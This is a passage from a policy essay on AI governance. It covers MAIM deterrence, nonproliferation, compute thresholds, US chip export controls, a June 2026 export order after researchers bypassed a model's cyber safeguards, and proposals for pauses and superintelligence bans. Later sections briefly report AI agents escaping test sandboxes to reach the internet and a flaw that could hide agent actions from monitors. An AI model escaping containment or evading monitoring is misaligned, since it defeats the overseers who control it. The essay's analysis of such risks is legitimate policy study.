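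Deterrence is easier with nuclear weapons than under MAIM. A nuclear state only has to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM a state would have to act first, based on a guess about how some chips are being used. Iran may be the better nuclear comparison. The US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By May 2026, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors into those sites, and the US and Israel had gone to war with it. Donald Trump said the war was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. The earlier strikes had evidently not ended the concern about a bomb, and they left outsiders knowing less about the programme.

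The competitiveness part works only if a state can race to adopt AI without appearing to race for dominance. This will be difficult when the same data centres serve both purposes.

### A weapon in safe hands

The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, which makes some sense for a device that does nothing until a person launches it. Limiting AI to a short list of approved owners would likewise make everyone safer if AI is dangerous only in the wrong hands. But it would not help much if an AI system could act against its owner, because a future system that escaped from a well-run American laboratory could be as dangerous as one that escaped from anywhere else.

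Having fewer laboratories would still help. Suppose each one has a 2% chance per year of losing control of such a system, independently of the others. With N laboratories, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

**1 − 0.98ᴺ.**

That chance is 64% a year with fifty laboratories and about 10% with five, but it is still 2% with only one. Anyone who finds even 2% unacceptable needs rules that also bind the approved owners, which is why some people who fear a successor want a treaty banning superintelligence.

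The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that AI is a weapon. Toner describes it as purely about keeping dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking chips, securing model weights, and building safeguards into models. The case for MAIM doesn't depend on this assumption, because a government has reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence whether or not it expects the rival to control it.

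Toner also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation fear AI takeover at least as much as misuse but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. She calls misuse a "fig leaf" for these fears. This confuses the argument, because people defend a permanent regime against terrorists when they want a short delay before something much larger. She exempts frontier targets and loss of control from her case against nonproliferation, which is reasonable while only the largest clusters could produce a successor. But the ability to escape human control would be a fixed capability too, and if one laboratory reached it, others could probably reach it later with fewer chips.

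### The case against

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that nonproliferation would be an appealing approach, "possibly even a necessary one", if future AI were superintelligent. They reject it because they do not expect AI to become superintelligent. They also point out that know-how spreads, that the cost of training a leading model is trivial for a state, and that criminals will ignore licences. Watching data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to get the same result.

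Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation creates dangers. If a few companies supply everybody, a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in thousands of applications, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. If the weights leak, a country that relied on secrecy has no other defence. Only employees of those few companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires. And a developer that tries to stop misuse centrally may give its model more access to people's private data, such as search histories, to judge their intentions. They point out that this gives AI systems more power, which is what people who fear superintelligence want to avoid.

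In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they judge how "extraordinary" an intervention is by the degree to which it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure is more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative exists. They rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and export controls on chips as modest. Compulsory licences for models, or limits on where researchers may travel, would be far more extraordinary.

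This test can also be applied to the NPT. The treaty restricts countries that have harmed nobody, but it followed two atomic bombings and went through ordinary ratification. An AI treaty approved by legislatures would likewise avoid the complaint about executive power. The complaint about anticipated harm is harder to answer, and someone who fears an irreversible failure will say that the test requires evidence that would come too late to use.

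Narayanan and Kapoor fear that modest controls will grow. They argue that an AI regime, unlike the nuclear one, would need rebuilding every few years, and that the next powerful digital technology would bring the same demands. Two of their three historical examples show governments overreaching but also retreating. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, but Congress passed something narrower. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but court rulings and policy changes later loosened the restrictions. The third example, the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, supports their fear better.

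### What a few months would buy

Derek Thompson replies, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. If so, past technologies are a poor guide, and a government may have to stop a company from selling something before anyone understands it. In his own essay, Thompson also worries that AI systems will start building better AI systems. If that happened, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Nonproliferation would then be easier to sustain, but it would bring the concentrated power that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

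Toner makes a more modest case for delay. Her "adaptation buffer" is the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. She wants society to use that time to prepare defences such as broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Governments can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide release or by forecasting the capability sooner.

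The federal policy on screening DNA orders, which takes eleven months to come fully into force, shows how delaying open releases could help. If a model that could help a novice make a virus appeared on the day the policy was announced, and open models matched it four months later, the country would be exposed for seven months. Delaying the open models by those seven months would allow the screening to be in place first. A further ten-year delay would add much less protection and require far more policing.

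Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could give defenders more time, and on delays this short they differ from Toner mostly in emphasis. They worry that governments will use the delay as a substitute for the defences. If training suddenly became much cheaper, a government that had relied on the delay instead would be unprepared for the new attackers.

Toner does not think the strategy is sure to work. Several dangerous capabilities could arrive at once, or water companies and hospitals could take too long to change. She is even less hopeful about AI systems that might take over, because people have often adapted to new weapons but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

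## How do controls on computing power and model access work?

To delay a dangerous AI model by even a few months, a government needs something it can find and withhold. Published methods and leaked weights don't qualify, because anyone can copy them. Computing power, or compute, is a better candidate, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make a detailed case for using it. They name four properties:

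- Compute is detectable. A leading cluster contains tens of thousands of chips and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, whereas people can go on copying a paper after its publisher takes it down.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second.
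- Its supply chain is concentrated. Besides the near-monopolies of TSMC and ASML, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when the paper came out.

These properties would let officials see who is training large models, steer chips towards research they favour, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of finished models would not be enough. Running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy. A model can also do damage before its developer releases it, as OpenAI's research models later did. The paper mentions both criminals who use AI to design pathogens and models that pursue goals nobody intended. Someone who holds the product view can support compute controls because of the criminal threat alone.

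The paper also admits that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute. It recommends leaving small-scale computing alone and using compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.

### Reports, licences, locations and customers

Under a reporting threshold, a developer must tell the government about any training run above a certain size, such as the 10^26 operations in the revoked US order of 2023. Reporting helps officials decide which runs to examine, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Sastry and colleagues also discuss making cloud companies, which rent out computing power, report large runs. Officials could then compare these reports with the developers' own.

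An export licence requirement blocks a sale until the government approves it. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and how to judge applications. BIS nearly always rejects applications under a "presumption of denial", while applicants have a real chance under "case-by-case review". After a chip leaves the country, the buyer can resell it.

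Location verification is meant to detect the resale of chips. In one proposed method, a server in a known place sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip.

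Customer checks cover people who rent chips instead of buying them. A cloud provider has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, much as a bank does before opening an account. These checks are weak when a provider prefers not to know, so a BIS rule of November 2026 puts pressure on the provider's chip suppliers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to supply information about its customers, the company selling it chips is presumed to have known of a prohibited use.

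### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less calculation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take, after n years,

**10^26 ÷ gⁿ.**

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations, the amount that triggers a report, would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, or 4% of that threshold. At sixfold a year, it would take about 4.6 × 10^23, or less than half of one percent. A developer could then reach the same capability without having to report it.

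The threefold rate is close to an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. A sixfold rate is slightly above that range but still plausible, because they measured how well models predict text, which misses most of the gains from later stages of training.

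Chips also get cheaper. Sastry and colleagues report that the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled every two to two and a half years. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.5 million in three years.

A regulator would have to lower the threshold every year to track one fixed capability. It would have to raise the threshold to track the most advanced models of the day, because the compute used for notable models has doubled about every six months. If that pace continued for three years, a threshold that started at 10^26 would have to rise 64-fold, to 6.4 × 10^27. That is over 1,700 times higher than a threshold that had fallen threefold each year to follow the original capability. A legislature that writes one number into a statute has to choose between these two purposes.

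Compute used after training adds another problem. A model often does better if it works on a question for longer, or if it produces many answers and a second program picks the best. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer. Ten thousand attempts at one hard problem take about 2 × 10^18, which is a fifty-millionth of 10^26. The user might get a much better answer, but the compute counted for training would not change. Further training can also alter a model with little compute, sometimes by removing its safeguards.

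Sastry and colleagues accept that training compute is only a rough proxy and expect direct tests of capability to allow better-targeted rules. Until those tests are reliable, a compute threshold is most useful as an easy way to choose which models to examine, though falling below it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Rivalry with China or control of AI?

American chip controls use these instruments, but their purpose may not be to make AI safer. One test is whether a rule would also restrict an American company doing the same thing as a foreign one.

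The first broad US export controls on chips, issued on 7 October 2022, were directed at how China obtains, makes and develops semiconductors, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them a year later, and its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* gave China's military modernisation as the reason. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs thinks the main goal was to keep cutting-edge capabilities from China. A weaker Chinese AI industry might make the world safer or less safe, but the controls still let an American laboratory buy as many chips as it could afford.

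In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which came closer to controlling AI itself. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. Eighteen allies and partners received a broad exemption for chips. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. The remaining countries faced national caps, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among them.

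The stated reasons, too, extended beyond China. They included malicious actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or human rights abuses. The rule was also meant to keep the industry in the US. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said the Biden administration was asking how to keep American leadership in AI. Large cloud companies could get a general permission to build abroad if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the US and partner countries. This would have left most of the chips where friendly governments could regulate them, although the rule itself didn't regulate how anyone used them there.

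The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That left a gap that Chinese companies were already using. They could not buy the best chips but apparently could rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, told ChinaTalk that Malaysia alone had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

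In January 2026 the administration loosened controls on chip sales to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the amount American customers had received. An independent American laboratory had to confirm the chips' performance, and Chinese buyers had to screen their remote users.

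These conditions would keep the US ahead, but they do not require a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or secure the models' weights. That omission is odd if the danger lies in AI itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals may therefore be better evidence of American policy than of how much compute China gained.

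### The rental gap and the defence bill

BIS tried to close the rental gap with an interim rule released on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US and its supplier files monthly reports.

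The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At 16-bit precision, these chips could perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run that achieved 40% of that peak would take over ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the limit looks strict now. If the efficiency estimates are right, in three years the same model would need only 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which would take about 20 weeks, or 4.6 × 10^23, which would take 18 days. A Chinese company could then train it on a rented cluster just under today's limit.

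A company might also rent smaller clusters from several unrelated operators. The rule would probably still cover them if the company used them together for one training run, because it adds up data centres that share computing work.

The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule covered these rentals all along.

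The interim rule tightened the rules on rented chips, but it also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which contained the only general export control on model weights. This combination makes sense as policy towards China, but less sense as a way to contain dangerous models.

Congress wants to go further. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The three bills cover different parts of the supply chain:

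- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a revised text with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. An earlier version, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), copied the procedure by which Congress reviews major arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor stocks of them.
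- The Match Act would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. The negotiators softened it, so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the bills gained momentum from scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore accused of helping China get restricted chips. The case for the bills was again about China, although location tracking would also help any government that later wanted to enforce a limit on AI development.

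A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the bills could backfire. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Export controls may not have caused that increase, since China had its own reasons to want a domestic supplier. But supporters of compute governance should share his worry, because if buyers move to chips that the US neither makes nor tracks, the supply chain becomes less concentrated and American officials lose some of their ability to see who is training what.

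He also quotes the chip industry's warning that the tracking requirement is untested and may not be feasible. This objection is weaker now that Nvidia, according to Eastland, has announced that some of its overseas cloud customers will have to use software that can track where its chips are. The announcement doesn't settle whether the software would still work if a chip's owner tried to fool it.

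### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to particular models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block certain cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only a limited group could use it. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

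On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Business Standard, it required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer working in California use either model.

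Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, whom the letter did not bar from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this the "net effect" of the order. The company objected that a narrow flaw should not be cause for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers.

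A senior government official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had led to the controls, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found the order novel in several ways. The department had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. One of the powers the department cited concerns the risk that technology will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but knew of no precedent for using this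 power to require licences for all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let selected American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were about 100 of these organisations. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and government researchers had tested it. According to Engadget, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

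Apart from the legal instrument, this looks like a product recall. A safety feature failed, an outsider reported the failure, the maker withdrew and repaired the product, and officials tested the repair before sales resumed. The worry was what people might do with Fable 5, and nobody claimed that it had acted on its own.

A product regulator, however, would have named the defect, said what repair would be enough, and protected everyone from the product until then. The Commerce Department's letter instead restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users that way, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in Toronto lost it. Anthropic couldn't, so it shut the model down worldwide, which made the order work like a recall.

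The government may have chosen export controls mainly because they were available and quick. No US agency has clear authority to recall an AI model, but the Commerce Secretary could impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. There is also a reasonable security argument for acting fast when a flaw might help a foreign intelligence service break into computers. Anthropic replied that less capable models already on the market could find the same software flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 protected people from very little. The government never published the evidence outsiders would need to judge.

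The episode also affected other developers. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

The order could take effect within hours only because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or could cut off. If the company had published Fable 5's weights, neither an export licence nor a recall would have worked.

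## What must be true for a pause or a ban to make sense?

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 only after the model had gone on sale, but people who fear a successor want governments to act before anyone builds one.

Politicians and campaigners often use "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably. A pause lasts until a set date or until something specific has changed. A moratorium lasts until a government has written rules. A ban has no planned end and lasts until somebody repeals it. A ban on superintelligence needs much more justification than a short pause, since a company might stop work for a fortnight because of one faulty server.

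### The argument for a ban

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies could build superintelligence soon.
2. They could not keep it under control.
3. People could not recover from losing control.
4. Governments can enforce a ban.

Splitting up p in the cost-benefit test, p × L > C, shows how much each premise contributes:

**a × b × c × e × L > C**

Here a, b and c are the probabilities of the first three premises, each assuming the ones before it, and e is the share of the danger that a ban would remove. If a is 50%, b is 20%, c is 50% and e is 50%, their product is 2.5%, so the loss has to be more than 40 times the cost. Halving any one of these numbers raises the threshold to 80 times, which makes little difference to someone who thinks the loss is human extinction. But e can also be zero if developers abroad continue at the same speed, or negative if those who continue are more reckless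 than those who stop.

Supporters of a ban don't need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes two AI company employees who back the bill. One, at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome. The other, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and does not want to gamble.

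There is some evidence that superintelligence could come soon. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. But well-specified tasks are the easiest to measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object that progress on them is weak evidence of power in the world. A defender of the ban can reply that if superintelligence is impossible or decades away, a law against it prohibits nothing that anyone can make, so it does little harm. This reply works only for a law limited to superintelligence, and not for a limit on much weaker models, which some people want precisely because nobody knows where the danger starts.

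The dispute over control is partly about whether the risk is fixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is not. He says the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

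That is a fair objection to treating b as a constant. But every company able to build such a system would have to make the right choices, and a company that has spent billions on a model is poorly placed to decide that it is unsafe. Existing containment can also fail. In OpenAI's tests that autumn, AI agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI added that it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors. These systems were far short of superintelligence, so the results cast doubt on present safeguards but don't show that better ones are impossible.

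Whether a failure would be final is harder to test. People regained control after the escapes that companies disclosed in 2026, which suggests that failures may start small and developers may learn from them. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that somebody built carelessly or uses maliciously. If so, one bad system might face many good ones. However, the record of past failures could hardly include one that nobody survived. And if the defending systems come from similar companies using similar training methods, they may share a flaw.

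Enforcement depends first on other countries. Senator Bernie Sanders, the bill's Senate sponsor, told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Ronald Reagan had agreed a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now". That precedent gives some reason to think rivals would be willing to talk, but the 1987 treaty covered missiles, which inspectors could count. Inspections of AI chips could work the same way, but they wouldn't capture new ideas for using those chips better.

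Suppose that a dangerous system is five years away, that the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and that training becomes three times as efficient each year. The two trends together multiply effective compute by 12 a year, so the system needs 12⁵, or about 250,000, times as much as today. If governments froze the size of training runs, better methods alone would have to supply the increase:

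**3ⁿ = 250,000, so n ≈ 11.3 years.**

A perfectly enforced freeze would therefore provide about six years of delay. The delay might be longer, because researchers need compute to discover better methods, or shorter, if AI systems speed up the research. Either way, a ban that limits only compute would be temporary in effect. A lasting ban would also have to restrict research, which is far more intrusive than inspecting buildings.

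### From an open letter to prison terms

In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who called for prohibiting superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Senate bill from Sanders, quotes both texts in its findings. The draft treaty on superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares is president.

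In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar set out an American version of a ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Casar, a Texas Democrat, is its House sponsor. Amodei published the first part of his own proposal the same month and the second in November.

| Proposal | What would stop | Trigger | What would end it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training | A model more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months or more | Voluntary, with a government moratorium if companies refused |
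| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | None specified |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Training and some research | 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | Chip tracking, inspections and action against violators |
| Sanders-Casar bill: pause | Training, modification and first release | 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly | A new department is staffed and has made rules | Fines, prison, bans from the industry |
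| Sanders-Casar bill: ban | Development and deployment | AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity | Repeal | Up to 20 years in prison, forfeiture |
| Amodei's principles, 2026 | Training or deployment | A capability threshold that safety work has not matched | Safety work catches up | A law that Congress has yet to write |

The 2023 letter relied on goodwill, and no leading laboratory stopped. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, that year. The 2025 statement sets a stricter condition for lifting the prohibition, but it doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus.

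The MIRI treaty is much more specific. It would limit training to 10^24 operations, well below most estimates of the compute used for GPT-4, a 2023 model, although people could keep using existing models. Members would also have to put any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen such chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so anyone trying to exceed the limit sooner would need a cluster large enough to fall under the rules. But if training became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in a little over two months. The treaty therefore also restricts research on better training methods.

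The American bill's definition of superintelligence narrowed after its sponsors announced it. The summary by Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A prosecutor might argue that some models already on the market fit this description. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill introduced later that month covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. That is a better definition for a crime with a 20-year sentence, although people will still disagree about which fields count.

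A ban would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already helps companies build better AI, so officials would have to decide how much of this help to allow.

The temporary part of the bill, which its sponsors call a pause, is a moratorium because it lasts until new rules exist. According to The Standard, it would continue until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed, so a president who left posts empty or a Congress that withheld money could prolong it without a vote for a ban. During the moratorium, nobody could modify or fine-tune the covered systems. Without an exception for repairs, a developer could not fix a dangerous model by retraining it.

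After the pause, companies would need government approval to develop or release the most advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and Sanders and Casar also include a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve (MeriTalk, 2026). These penalties are harsher than damages, but they still deter only people who expect someone to be around to enforce them.

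Both versions of the bill are in committee and will expire with this Congress in January 2027. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants it at the top of their agenda. Even if Congress passed the bill, a president could veto it.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet he would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds before safety and security have improved to match, according to WPXI. A company at such a threshold would have to pause until it met the safety and security conditions. He differs from Sanders mainly in expecting the conditions to be achievable and in wanting development to continue between thresholds.

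His other principles are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* describes the proposed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. If each model helped build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, which would allow about 26 generations. The shorter wait gives staff time to look for obvious problems, but it would do little to slow AI systems that keep improving their successors.

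OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, argues that companies must keep building smarter AI, but supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Stopping without fearing a successor

Part of the Sanders-Casar ban would make sense even if AI never had aims of its own. That part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the sponsors' summary gives overthrowing the US government as an example. It would cover a system that did this on a general's orders as well as one that did it unprompted.

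Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. According to Axios, they say a delay would ease four problems: loss of control, governments having too little time to make policy, power concentrated in a few companies and countries, and mass job loss. Of these, only loss of control requires a system that escapes its makers.

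Even less had to be true for the pauses at AI companies in 2026 to make sense. They looked like a safety hold in a car factory, where a manufacturer that finds a fault in the brakes stops the line until it has repaired the fault. OpenAI had committed to slowing or stopping work on systems it could not adequately safeguard.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety rules. During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned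 run on hold while it trained smaller ones and looked for evidence that its safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, though the public learned this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access.

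Meanwhile, in a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pause, whereas in a car recall the regulator has some say over whether the brakes have been fixed.

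No particular incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November Amodei said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to strengthen security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic had moved more than 100 additional employees to this work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. As a planned precaution, the delay is a better precedent than a pause forced by an accident. But, as with OpenAI's pauses, the company that wants to sell the model decides whether security and alignment are good enough to proceed.

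Opposition to data centres often has nothing to do with what an AI system might do. Local ballots in November 2026 included about 45 measures on data centres, and roughly 33 restrictive ones passed, according to Landes. Voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Building the data centre two counties away would presumably satisfy many of them, but it would not address the concerns of someone who fears an AI successor.

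The U.S. Senate bill on data centres mixes these motives. It would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres, including very dense or liquid-cooled sites above 20 megawatts. Its findings cover job losses and the danger from AI, and cite Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". But before construction could resume, Congress would also have to pass laws that protect household electricity bills, the climate and local communities' right to refuse data centres, share AI's gains with workers, and require federal approval of AI products before release. Congress would then have to expressly end the moratorium.

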